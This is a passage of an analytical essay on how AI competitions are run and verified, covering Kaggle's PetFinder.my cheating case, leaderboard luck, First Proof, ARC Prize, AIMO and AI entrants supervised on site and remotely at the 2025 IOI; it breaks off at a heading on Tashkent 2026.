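Nobody noticed the stored answers for nine months. Benjamin Minixhofer, a student who had finished sixth, then volunteered to help PetFinder.my put the winning programs to use, and found the answers while working through the code. He calculated that without them the entry would have scored about 0.43 and placed roughly 100th. Kaggle disqualified the team and gave a lifetime ban to the member it considered mainly responsible. That member apologised, said he would return the prize money and lost his job at a software company that advertised its Kaggle champions.

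Switching off the internet can't prevent this kind of cheating because the answers are already stored in the entry. The test was vulnerable because it used listings from a public website. Using unpublished data would have prevented the cheating, and so would rerunning the winning entry on new pets, for which it had no stored answers. Minixhofer wanted Kaggle to make every solution public. Kaggle's rules required winners to put their code under an open licence, but not to publish it. At the least, an organiser should have someone read the winning code before paying the prize.

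### How a leaderboard flatters the best score

No one has to cheat for a leaderboard to mislead. Suppose a test has n problems and an entry solves each with probability p. The standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 50 problems and a true success rate of one half, the standard error of an entry's score is √(0.25/50), or about 0.07. If 50 entries are all equally good, the luckiest will on average score about 2.25 standard errors above their true rate. That is 2.25 × 0.07, or about 0.16, which is eight problems out of 50, so the top entry will solve about 33 problems when its true level is 25.

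The table gives the expected excess in percentage points, with a true success rate of one half.

| Equally good entries | 50 problems | 500 problems | 5,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 11 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 16 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 7.2 | 2.3 |

The 50 entries could come from 50 teams or from one team that keeps its best attempt. Tightening a daily cap reduces this bias only modestly. Over a 90-day contest, lowering the cap from five submissions a day to one cuts the possible attempts from 450 to 90, but on 50 problems the excess falls only from about eleven problems to about nine. Caps are much more useful against someone trying to deduce individual answers.

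The private leaderboard removes most of a team's own selection bias. If a team picks the entry with its luckiest public score, that entry still averages 25 out of 50 on new problems. Letting each team choose two final entries brings back some of the bias, about two problems when the entries are equally good. The bias also returns when the organiser compares teams. With 50 equally good teams on a 50-problem private test, luck decides the winner, whose score will again be about eight problems too high. This is acceptable for awarding a prize, but the winning score is a poor measure of the system. An organiser who wants to publish a measurement should run the winning program once more on a third set of problems.

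These figures are upper limits because variants of one program, like repeated attempts at one problem, are not independent. Most Kaggle contests also have far more than 50 test examples, and their public and private rankings have generally agreed well. Contests with a few dozen hard mathematics problems have much less protection.

### First Proof's first round

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic won't hand over the internal files of their best models, so an organiser can't freeze those models and run them offline. The organiser can instead let entrants run their own systems, releasing the problems at a fixed time and accepting answers until a deadline, as the IMO did with technology firms in 2026.

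First Proof's first round, in February 2026, added a step known as commit-then-reveal. Its 11 authors took ten questions from their own research, each with a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. They published the questions and their encrypted solutions on 5 February, then released the readable solutions on 13 February. This kept entrants from reading the answers early and prevented the authors from changing them unnoticed after seeing what the machines produced.

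The organizers let people use the web and any AI system, asked for full transcripts, and did not grade the results. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that OpenAI's model appeared to have proved five of the ten problems and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six, though experts disagreed about one of those. Together the two companies solved as many as eight, at least partially. The best public models had proved two in the organizers' own tests, and outsiders using public models proved one more after a week of work.

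The gap could have come from better unreleased models, better harnesses or mathematicians' help. Google said no human had intervened. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a looser process. The company used successive versions of a model still in training, so the entrant changed during the week. Staff sometimes suggested retrying a strategy that had looked promising, asked for clearer proofs after hearing from experts, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that the evaluation was not properly controlled, and withdrew its claim to have solved one further problem.

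It published its attempts at midnight Pacific time at the end of 13 February, the day the authors released their own solutions. An organiser can remove any doubt about the order by making entrants commit to their answers too. Each entrant would publish a hash of its answers before the reveal. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

The secrecy was also imperfect because encryption protected only the authors' copies of the solutions. One author, Martin Hairer, had earlier posted a brief sketch of his proof on his homepage, and ChatGPT cited it as if it were a detailed proof. Another, Tamara Kolda, thought the best machine answer to her question was better than her own solution, then found that answer's main idea in an existing paper.

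### The second and third rounds

For the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves. They turned down offers to test the companies' unreleased models, according to an article from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. Entrants supplied software that called publicly available models. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the software received ten problems and had 24 hours to return the answers, with no further contact. The organisers started each system on a fresh rented computer and later published its code, logs and costs. This froze the entrants' software, although the models still ran on their owners' servers.

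The problem authors promised not to discuss their questions with AI systems unless the provider kept no data, and not to work for AI companies from March to September. Within those limits, they tried the ten problems on several models for up to 30 minutes each, and no model solved any of them. They could not try ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because it was not available without data retention. It passed five in the real test, so the earlier trials gave little indication of how hard the problems were for the strongest public model.

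Each author also registered a statement about the problem's novelty and difficulty before the test. Richard Schwartz, who had recently solved a famous problem about paper Möbius bands, set a variant of it. He predicted that a machine would need to either find its own proof or translate his published one. Three of the four systems passed, all by translating his proof, sometimes line by line and without proper credit. Even when a problem is sealed, a machine can draw on related published work, and statements like Schwartz's help readers judge how much the machine had to add.

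About 30 referees, who did not know which system had written which answer, judged the proofs. If a pass means that a proof needed at most minor corrections, the results were:

| System | Passes out of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, from a team mainly at ETH Zurich | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness, from UCLA | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt | 5 | $117 |
| Momus, from Princeton | 1 | $1,014 |

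ProofCouncil submitted nothing for problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors until the harness stopped retrying. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model it mostly relied on, solved that problem. Timeouts also corrupted parts of Momus's run. An organiser who relies on a company's servers needs a rule for such failures, such as rerunning any problem for which the log shows a server error and no answer.

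The third round, in October, had ten new problems, five systems and a penalty for wrong answers, meant to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no proof. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine problems for $1,888 and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested directly, solved seven for $36. It describes both results as gains of two problems over June. ProofCouncil's gain is two only if problem 6 is added to the six answers the referees passed in June.

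Humanize was the only system that used an open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and it solved none of the ten problems. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models behind all five systems, and Kimi K3 was the only one that entrants ran themselves. An offline contest like Kaggle's would therefore have excluded every system that solved a problem. Its winner could have competed honestly and still shown almost nothing about what AI can do in research mathematics.

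Ten problems are too few to measure small gains. At a success rate near one half, the standard error of the difference between two rounds is about 2.2 problems, so a rise from five to seven could come from luck or an easier set. The gap between nine and zero on the same ten problems is far too large to be luck. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), an essay by a mathematician, describes First Proof as probably the most comprehensive picture research mathematicians have, but adds that it has not run long enough to extrapolate from.

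Once the organisers release the solutions, the problems can't serve as a sealed test again. The UCLA group passed five problems in the official June run. Many of the same people then worked on a new harness, Ansatz. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ansatz passed all ten. One of the ten was only a partial result, a model judged the other nine, and some of the searches continued over several sessions. The human solutions had also been public for months when the paper appeared. Ansatz may well be a better system, but we can't tell by how much from the two scores.

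### What each scheme leaves open

| Scheme | What it rules out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen program, run offline on hidden problems | Searching, human help and changes during the run | Answers stored in the entry, if the test data were ever public |
| Organiser runs the entrant's software, which calls a company's model | Human help through the harness, and discarded runs | A change of model on the company's side, or server failures |
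| Problems released at a fixed time, with a deadline | Preparation on those exact problems, if the secrecy held | Human help, discarded attempts, and a different system from the one announced |

None of these measures rules out the possibility that the training data contained something close to the solution. Only specialists can judge this, by comparing the answers with the literature after the contest, so the organiser has to publish the answers in full.

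The middle scheme is the best available for closed models, but the organiser has to trust the company, because the problems go to its servers when the run starts and the organiser can't see which model replies. A company has little reason to cheat in a minor contest, but much more if a prize or headline is at stake. Running the same software again a few weeks later, on new problems of similar difficulty, would expose a large difference between the contest model and the public one.

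For a contest with both open and closed models, separate rankings are better than one set of rules that suits neither. First Proof plans to test the two groups separately in its next round, in January 2027, partly to find out how the open-weight systems fail.

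## Prize conditions at the ARC Prize and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

An organiser who offers money can ask more of entrants than one who only publishes a ranking. A prize can reward entrants for reaching a set score by a set date and persuade them to publish code and trained models that they would otherwise keep private. It also gives them a reason to cheat, as the PetFinder.my winners did for $10,000, and to gamble on a lucky run. The ARC Prize and AIMO have dealt with these problems since 2024. Both run offline code competitions on Kaggle with hidden problems, and each had a fund of about $2 million for its latest round.

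### ARC's puzzles and hidden sets

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize, devised the ARC-AGI test in 2019 to see whether a machine can infer a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, one before a change and one after it, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. In one published puzzle, the first grid of each pair is three squares by three, with some squares coloured and the rest black. The solver turns it into a nine-by-nine grid by replacing each coloured square with a copy of the whole original grid and each black square with a three-by-three black block. No text explains the rule, and an answer counts only if every square is right.

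*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, describes a study in which people without prior training proved able to solve all the puzzles in the second version, ARC-AGI-2. (This doesn't mean that any one person solved them all.) When that version came out in March 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 1.3% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 none, according to eWeek, which also gives the sizes of its four sets:

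| Set | Puzzles | Who can see it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | Everyone | Practice |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Everyone | Entrants' own tests |
| Semi-private | 120 | The organisers, and companies whose models they test | Live Kaggle leaderboard and tests of commercial models |
| Private | 120 | The organisers | Final ranking |

The semi-private and private sets are separate because testing a commercial model sends every question to the model's owner, while the private puzzles go only to programs running on Kaggle's own machines. A semi-private score is therefore slightly weaker evidence than a private one.

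In 2025 and 2026, the target was to solve 85% of the private set within Kaggle's limit of 12 hours on four L4s, a modest Nvidia graphics processor. The best entry of 2025 cost $0.20 a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. If a run covers both hidden sets, its 240 puzzles cost about $48 in total.

A system can pass a threshold on 120 puzzles partly by luck. One that would solve 82% of such puzzles in the long run has more than a one-in-five chance of reaching 85% on a particular set of 120. ARC Prize limits the effect of luck by scoring entries on the private set only once, after the contest closes.

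### Publishing the code before seeing the score

The 2024 ARC Prize used ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the benchmark. MindsAI had the highest private score, 55.5%, but chose not to publish its method and so could not win a prize. The ARChitects took first place with 53.5%. The prize money did not persuade the leading team to publish, so the best method made public was the one with the second-highest score.

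ARC Prize strengthened its open-source terms for 2025. ARC Prize's 2026 rules require participants to publish their solutions before they receive official private scores. A team can no longer wait for its official result before deciding whether secrecy is worth more than the prize, and must decide when it knows only its place on the live leaderboard. Entrants must release their own code under a licence that lets anyone use it freely, while code and models by other people need only a licence that permits public sharing. This allows entrants to build on open-weight models from large companies.

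The foundation can issue more or fewer awards "based on the spirit of the prize", which is uncomfortable for a team that has already given its code away. The organisers could easily list the grounds for refusing a prize.

The 2026 contest for ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, also paid for early publication. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* lists $37,500 in prizes at each of two milestones, in June and September, for the best solutions that teams had already published. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs won the first milestone with a small open-source language model that played by writing and running programs. Tufa Labs also won the final. This should reassure leading teams that worry that publishing in June will help rivals beat them in November, though one case is weak evidence.

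### OpenAI's o3 at two prices

Shortly after the 2024 contest, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of its o3 model on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, which had 100 puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the benchmark's second version, reports that o3 scored 76% at an estimated $200 a puzzle and 88% at an estimated $20,000. The higher-scoring run therefore cost about $2 million, as much as the whole prize fund for 2026.

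The higher score was above the 85% target, but o3 could not win the grand prize because OpenAI had not published the model, it ran on the company's own machines, and it cost far more than Kaggle's limits allowed. OpenAI had also trained it on about three quarters of the public training puzzles. The rules allow this, since the puzzles exist for practice, but the result doesn't show what the model would have done without preparation.

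The result changed how ARC Prize reports scores, because a percentage alone would not have distinguished a $200 answer from a $20,000 one. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, which is separate from the Kaggle contest and includes commercial models, plots each score against the cost per task. The foundation had already been preparing ARC-AGI-2, which it used for the 2025 contest. It chose puzzles that would be harder to solve by trying huge numbers of possible programs.

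### From 24% to 91% on the same machines

In 2025, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to the ARC-AGI-2 contest, and the winner solved 24.03% of the private puzzles. In the 2026 contest, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25%, and four teams passed 85%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Those four shared a $150,000 bonus. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen also received the first grand prize in the contest's history.

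| Year | Test | Winning private score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 72.56% |

Scores fell from 2024 to 2025 because the test was harder, so only the two ARC-AGI-2 rows can be compared directly to measure progress. The hardware and time limits were the same for both, so the cost per puzzle should also be close to $0.20.

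*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), a paper by one of the 2026 entrants, helps explain the jump. Frieder started from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model would take up 352 gigabytes, but four L4 chips hold only 96. Frieder therefore removed some parts of the model and compressed others to three bits per parameter. Several copies then wrote and tested programs to turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid, and another stage inspected the results and revised the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the live leaderboard. In Frieder's view, no single component was responsible for the result, but a strong open model was clearly necessary.

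ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* promised the grand prize to the top score because 2026 was the last year for ARC-AGI-2. Organisers should consider before launch that if nobody ever reaches a threshold, the money has no effect and entrants may stop believing in it.

### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small video games. At each step the system receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours and a set of permitted actions. The system is not told the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment.

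ARC Prize counts actions because a score based only on finishing would reward a system that pressed buttons at random until something worked. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions on each level with a baseline from people seeing the game for the first time. A system scores 100% if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. First exposure matters because people who already know a game's rules waste few moves and would set an unfairly strict standard.

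The action count does not measure compute. A system can calculate for an hour between two moves or, like Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, build its own copy of the game and practise there without using up any actions. Kaggle entrants had a separate compute limit of nine hours on one larger graphics processor.

The best score ARC Prize had verified for a commercial model rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI objected that the official harness was holding its model back. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes switching on two features of its service, one that keeps the model's earlier reasoning available to it and another that condenses a long history so the model can carry on. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that a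 harness "custom-made to solve the benchmark" was off limits, but that general settings open to every customer were acceptable. This is a workable rule that other organisers could copy, though it would have been better to set it before the first scores came out.

By September, ARC Prize had a standard harness that lets a model keep notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private set with this harness, at a cost of $26,000. ARC Prize also recorded 99.9% with what it calls a Provider Adapter, presumably a connection that uses the company's own features. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher figure, according to an October article in EconoTimes. Both results are genuine, but they differ by 37 points, so a score quoted without its harness is incomplete.

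Tufa Labs' winning offline system scored 72.56% on the private set. At $3 an hour, its nine hours of computing would cost $27, roughly a thousandth of the cost of Astra's run with the standard harness. But Tufa Labs built its system for this test, while Astra's harness was a general one, and the two scores come from different hidden games.

### AIMO's three progress prizes

XTX Markets launched AIMO in November 2023 with $10 million. Half is for a grand prize and up to half is for progress prizes, according to XTX Markets' *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches*. Each progress contest had two hidden sets of 50 new problems, one for the public leaderboard and one for the private leaderboard. The answers were whole numbers, so a computer could mark them.

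| | First (2024) | Second (2024–25) | Third (2025–26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Harder school competitions | National olympiads | Up to the IMO |
| Range of answers | 0 to 999 | 0 to 999 | 0 to 99,999 |
| Hardware | One P100 or two T4 chips | Four L4 chips | One H100 chip |
| Time for 50 problems | 9 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Top score | 29, by Numina | 34, by NVIDIA | 46, leading the board in April 2026 |

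Entrants could build on any open-weight model released by the contest's cutoff date. Rute (2024), in *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*, quotes AIMO's description of the second set of problems as "AI hard", meaning that they called for mathematical reasoning and would resist brute calculation or guesswork. A wider range of answers also makes a blind guess less likely to succeed, though models rarely guess blindly. More often, they work out a few small cases and spot a pattern without proving it.

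The AIMO Prize required teams to publish their code, method, data and model parameters to win a prize, which has produced useful releases. Numina won $131,072 in a field of 1,161 teams (PR Newswire, *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*, 2024). The second winner, a team from NVIDIA, collected 540,000 problems with 3.2 million worked solutions, trained its models on them, and trained another model to choose the best of many candidate solutions. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and the team released everything under a licence that permits commercial use.

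The third contest shows how much entrants depend on other people's models. The entry described in *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b with no further training. It ran the model on each problem eight times in parallel, let each copy write and run code, and took a weighted vote among the answers. This averaged 39.3 out of 50 on harder problems than those on which NVIDIA had scored 34. The smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31 with the same procedure. Nitarach tried more than 20 changes to the prompts and settings, and none reliably improved on the plain version.

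### A million-dollar cliff

A team that scored at least 47 out of 50 on both leaderboards would win the largest part of the progress fund. If no team did, the money rolled over to the next contest. This prize was about $795,000 in 2024. By the third contest it had grown to $1,589,248, according to the forum thread *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025), while first place alone was worth about $270,000. With the leader at 46, one more correct answer on each set could have been worth well over a million dollars.

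Teams must score at least 47 out of 50 on both the public and private sets, but in practice only the private set limits the role of luck, because teams can submit to the public leaderboard repeatedly. With one attempt at each set, a system that solves 90% of such problems has a 25% chance of scoring 47 or more on one set and a 6% chance of doing so on both. With repeated submissions, it will eventually score 47 on the public set.

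Luck also affected the ordinary ranking. Nitarach submitted the same program 21 times, and its scores ranged from 34 to 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The program had a 5.6% chance of scoring 42 on each attempt, so someone who used all 42 available submissions on the unchanged program had about a 91% chance of reaching that score at least once.

*Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (Nakago, 2026), a talk by another entrant, attributes much of the variation to how programs divided their time. Programs received the problems one at a time, in random order, and had to answer each before seeing the next. With five hours for 50 problems, an even split allows less than six minutes each. A program can gamble by answering the hardest problems after only a few attempts and saving the time for others. It will do worse on average but occasionally much better.

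Only the top places pay, so a riskier design can be the best choice. Suppose one design averages 39.3 with a standard deviation of 1.7, and a more variable one averages 38 with a standard deviation of 3. The first reaches 45 about once in 2,500 runs and the second about once in 100. If 200 teams submit the second design, about two of them should reach 45 and will probably beat every team that submitted the first. Nakago reports a similar simulation and thinks this is roughly what happened in the final ranking, which differed greatly from the public one.

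Nakago suggests showing programs all the problems at the start, so that they no longer have to gamble on how long to spend on each. Another idea is to accept several answers with a stated confidence in each, though Nakago warns that entrants could exploit this to work out hidden answers from their scores. More simply, the organiser could run each of the ten leading programs five times on the private set and rank them by their averages. This would cut the standard deviation from 1.7 to less than 0.8. It would take 250 hours on one H100, or $750 at $3 an hour, which is a trivial expense for a prize fund of $2 million.

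### Commercial models on the same problems

In March 2025 AIMO and OpenAI tested commercial models on the second contest's problems. Nitarach reports that they solved all 50 with enough compute, while the best Kaggle score was 34. The commercial models and the Kaggle entry differed in both weights and computing budget, so the 16-problem gap doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

The third AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize contest gives a better idea of how much the contest conditions limited entrants' scores, because by then OpenAI had published a strong open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. The organisers ran it outside Kaggle's limits and counted a problem as solved if any attempt gave the right answer. On the private set it solved about 45.5 problems with 20 attempts at each and about 49 with 100. Finding nearly all the answers therefore no longer required a company's unpublished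 model. Ordinary entrants could not do as well because they had less time and had to choose which answer to submit.

Voting is a poor way to choose among a model's answers. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the wrong answer will almost always win a vote over a thousand attempts, so voting does worse than a single attempt. Nitarach's best run scored 42, so voting missed at least three or four problems that the model could solve. Nobody reached 47 in the contest, which Nakago attributes mainly to this gap between finding an answer and recognising it. The organisers' figures assume a perfect selector, so they are an upper limit and not directly comparable with a Kaggle score.

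### The grand prize

AIMO will pay $5 million to the first publicly shared model that performs at the level of an IMO gold medal in an AIMO-approved competition. AIMO's proposed initial principles require much more than the progress prizes do. The model has to read the problems in the same format as human contestants and write solutions that people can read, and an expert panel marks them by the usual olympiad criteria. Its makers must follow AIMO's sharing protocol before they receive the money.

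The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize's conditions rule out numerical answers that a model reached by guesswork, and systems like Google's in 2024, which needed people to translate the problems into Lean. AIMO must also approve the competition, because otherwise any company could run its model on last year's paper and claim the prize.

A plausible candidate for this prize emerged at the 2026 IMO. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes NVIDIA's entry, a system built on its Nemotron 3 Ultra model. The system received the organisers' problem statements as text and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, without internet access, a proof checker or other tools. The paper also reports the machine-hours and the amount of text that the run used. Whether such a system qualifies depends on AIMO's approval of the event and on how much NVIDIA publishes. The phrase "publicly shared"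 can cover anything from a set of weights to the full training data.

In June 2026 AIMO tried the strictest reading of openness. AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest on six IMO-style problems, with experts marking the proofs. It allowed only the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus model families, whose developers publish the training data as well as the weights. gpt-oss-120b, the main model used in the third progress prize, was ineligible.

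### Do low limits measure thrift?

Frieder's and Nitarach's accounts describe a lot of work that has little to do with reasoning, such as fitting a model into memory, loading it quickly and allocating the available time. Someone who wants to know how well machines can solve puzzles might reasonably object that such contests reward efficient use of memory and time.

ARC Prize replies that efficiency is part of intelligence, so its leaderboard presents cost per task as a key measure. I accept this as an argument for reporting cost, but it doesn't justify any particular limit. A better justification is the total cost of running the entries. If each of the 15,154 entries in 2025 had used a full $48 run, the computing would have cost about $727,000. With a limit ten times higher, full runs would have cost over $7 million, several times the prize money.

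Tight limits on hardware and time still separate strong models from weak ones, at least among those that fit on the machine. On the same chip in the same five hours, gpt-oss-120b beat gpt-oss-20b by about eight problems, four times the effect of any change Nitarach made to the prompts. When Nitarach gave the smaller model 32 attempts per problem instead of eight, its score fell to 26 because each attempt had less time. Tight limits cannot rank models that don't fit. AIMO has dealt with this by providing a more powerful chip in the third contest and by testing commercial models separately.

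### What an open-source condition leaves out

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish their best models, so they can't win either prize. The top Kaggle score therefore doesn't measure the limit of what AI can do. In early 2025 the top entry on AIMO's leaderboard solved two thirds of its national-olympiad problems, while commercial models could solve all of them.

The organisers don't dispute this. AIMO's stated aim is a publicly shared model, and ARC Prize describes competing officially, with its private tests and prize money, as a privilege that "comes with a commitment to transparency and openness". Companies can still appear on ARC's separate leaderboard. Prize money probably wouldn't persuade them to accept these conditions. A few million dollars is small beside the commercial value of a leading model, and even MindsAI, a small team, turned down a much smaller sum rather than share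 its method.

There is also some evidence that the condition works. AIMO's review of the field (Frieder, 2025, in *AIMO Remarks*) found that open models were quickly catching up with closed ones wherever researchers agreed on the right test. The rise from 24% to 91% on ARC-AGI-2 fits this, and anyone can now study the winners' methods. But the prizes were not the only cause, since the entrants relied on open models that OpenAI, Alibaba and others had released for their own reasons.

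### Tuning to the test

Publishing a target lets entrants optimise for it, and results on the public set of ARC-AGI-3 show how far this can go. Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score there from 13.33% to 95.35%, and a pair of Anthropic models reached about 99% with it. Zeng and colleagues ran a cheaper model on every game, then reran the games that scored below 80 with a stronger one and kept the better score. This method depends on seeing the scores, which would be impossible on a hidden set. They state that ARC Prize had not verified their results.

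Tuning can also happen unintentionally. In late 2025, ARC Prize staff noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was using the correct names for the colours in the puzzles, even though the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The model had presumably learned the colour code from examples in its training data, so the format was not new to it, although this is different from knowing the hidden answers.

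ARC Prize has protected its benchmark by hiding the test sets, scoring the private one once, and replacing the whole test every year or so. It also bans harnesses written for the benchmark from its leaderboard for commercial models, but entrants in the Kaggle contest can tailor everything to ARC puzzles. Chen's 91.25% is therefore strong evidence that a purpose-built program can solve new puzzles of this kind for about 20 cents each, but much weaker evidence of how that program would handle an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

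New problems do expose some tuning. Nemotron-Cascade-2, a small model, had gold-medal performance on the 2025 IMO according to its developers. But in tests by AIMO's organisers on two sets of unseen problems from the third contest, gpt-oss-120b beat it on both, whether each model had one attempt per problem or a hundred. The IMO requires proofs and AIMO requires numerical answers, so this doesn't refute the original claim, but Nitarach takes it as evidence that strength on one test need not carry over to another.

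## Supervising entrants on site and at a distance

Kaggle can verify a prize entry because it runs the program itself, but organisers who want the strongest closed models in a contest have to check them another way. In 2025 the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) supervised one company at the contest site and let four others compete remotely. Its committees published unusually frank minutes about how this went.

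### Where the system runs

When a system runs on the organiser's machines, as at Kaggle, nobody has to watch the entrant's staff, because they can't reach the system. The remaining risk is what they put into it beforehand, such as the stored answers in the PetFinder.my contest.

An entrant can also bring its own machines to the contest. A supervisor can then see who uses the keyboard, unplug the network and count the processors, but has to take the entrant's word for which software is running. These checks work only if the whole system is in the room. If the entrant brings a laptop that sends each problem to a data centre, the supervisor can watch the laptop but can't see whether anyone at the data centre is helping.

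With a remote entrant, the organiser controls only the contest server. Through it, the organiser sets when the problems open, when submissions close, how many submissions each entrant can make and how much feedback they get. The limit on submissions matters a lot, judging by OpenAI's results on the 2024 IOI problems, which sberens quotes in a post on the programming-contest site Codeforces. With the official 50 submissions per problem, OpenAI's system would have averaged 156 points by choosing them at random, and its selection procedure added nearly 60. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection procedure, it scored 362.14, above the gold threshold. The official limit therefore lowered the system's score by about 150 points, and a server can enforce that limit wherever the machine is. But the organiser can't tell from the server who wrote a submitted program.

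### The AI contest at the 2025 IOI

The contest grew out of sponsorship talks. According to IOI's *International Committee Minutes of 23 July to 3 August Meetings* (2025), president Sun Teck Tan told the committee shortly before the olympiad in Sucre, Bolivia, that some AI companies had been invited to compete. Tan, treasurer Eljakim Schrijvers and Luca Versari of the technical committee had discussed this with sponsors after the committee's March meeting, without involving the rest of the committee. No company had signed an agreement, and only the one coming to Sucre had a protocol to follow.

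Tan told the committee that two companies would compete remotely, starting an hour after the students. By the time he addressed the delegates, the number had risen to four. Because the students were already in the hall when the companies started, a leak from a company could not reach them. However, the IOI ran a public scoreboard, so the companies could see which problems the students were finding easy.

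The committee drafted rules on what companies could say in public:

- The on-site company could say that IOI staff had verified that there was "no meaningful human interaction", and that it had followed the students' time and submission limits.
- The online companies had to say that their participation was "not verified or supervised in any way" with regard to human interaction, but that they had followed the same limits.

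Nobody could publish a result until 19:30 Bolivian time on 9 August, a week after the closing ceremony began. The embargo was meant to keep attention on the students and leave time to agree the exact wording. Benjamin Burton, a former IOI president, had hoped that AI would not "chew up the headlines", and mentioned the backlash that the mathematics olympiad had just faced over its own AI entrants. Companies also needed the IOI's approval to publish, which it promised not to withhold unreasonably, and they could not mention other AI companies. The committee asked every entrant to report all human interaction in as much detail as possible, to help it design later rules, but the minutes don't record any replies.

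Other organisers should copy the two prescribed statements, so that anyone who reads a company's announcement learns what the organiser checked. However, the committee did not define "meaningful", so it is unclear whether an engineer could restart a stalled run. The statements also leave out hardware.

Delegates heard the details the day before the first contest session, too late for the rules to reassure them, and Tan apologised for not telling them sooner. According to IOI's assembly minutes, Luxembourg's main concern was the lack of transparency, and delegates expressed anger about it several times. Australia worried about what some companies had claimed on social media about other competitions, and wanted the publicity rules strictly enforced. In a straw poll, most delegates were "mostly okay" with the event, but by then it was almost too late to cancel. New Zealand later proposed removing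 Tan from office, mainly over remarks about gay people, but also over complaints that included the secrecy around the AI contest. The proposal failed because the vote, 39 to 34 in favour, fell short of the required two-thirds majority.

The delegates never learned what the companies had paid. Schrijvers told the committee that the sums were "substantial" but belonged to private sponsorship agreements, while another committee member, Fredrik Niemelä, told the assembly that he felt they were not enough. The following February, Schrijvers put the IOI's total central sponsorship at roughly €300,000, which gives some idea of the scale. An organiser that takes money from entrants and also certifies their results has a conflict of interest, and should at least publish the price, as IOAI did with its €25,000 fee for extra models.

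In a group discussion later that week, delegates still voted 32 to 1 for an AI contest, with a strong push to allow only on-site entrants. The scientific committee also recommended that the IOI officially accept only on-site results. It wanted companies to bring their hardware and the IOI to monitor them and enforce limits. It aimed to avoid disturbing the students' contest and to prevent human help and leaked problems. It also warned that the extra work would be worthwhile only if the benefit to the IOI was very significant.

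### OpenAI's sixth place

The best-known result came from the remote group. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* reports that OpenAI's system placed sixth, behind five of the 330 students and ahead of every other AI entrant. OpenAI combined several general-purpose models, none of them trained for the IOI. The best was the one it had used on that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The year before, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's system had scored in the 49th percentile, just missing a bronze medal.

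OpenAI followed the time limit and the 50-submission cap, and the IOI let online entrants say that they had followed these rules. The claim that no human helped rests on the company's word. Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI solved a problem for the machine, and the company's other results that summer make sixth place believable. The main worry is unintentional help rather than deliberate cheating. OpenAI's staff steered some of its later First Proof runs, and honest engineers can easily do the same during a five-hour contest without thinking of it as help. A supervisor in the room would have noticed any such steering.

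It would help to compare OpenAI's well-documented, unsupervised entry with the supervised one. But the minutes don't name the on-site company or give any entrant's score, so readers know almost nothing about the supervised entry.

### Tashkent, 2026

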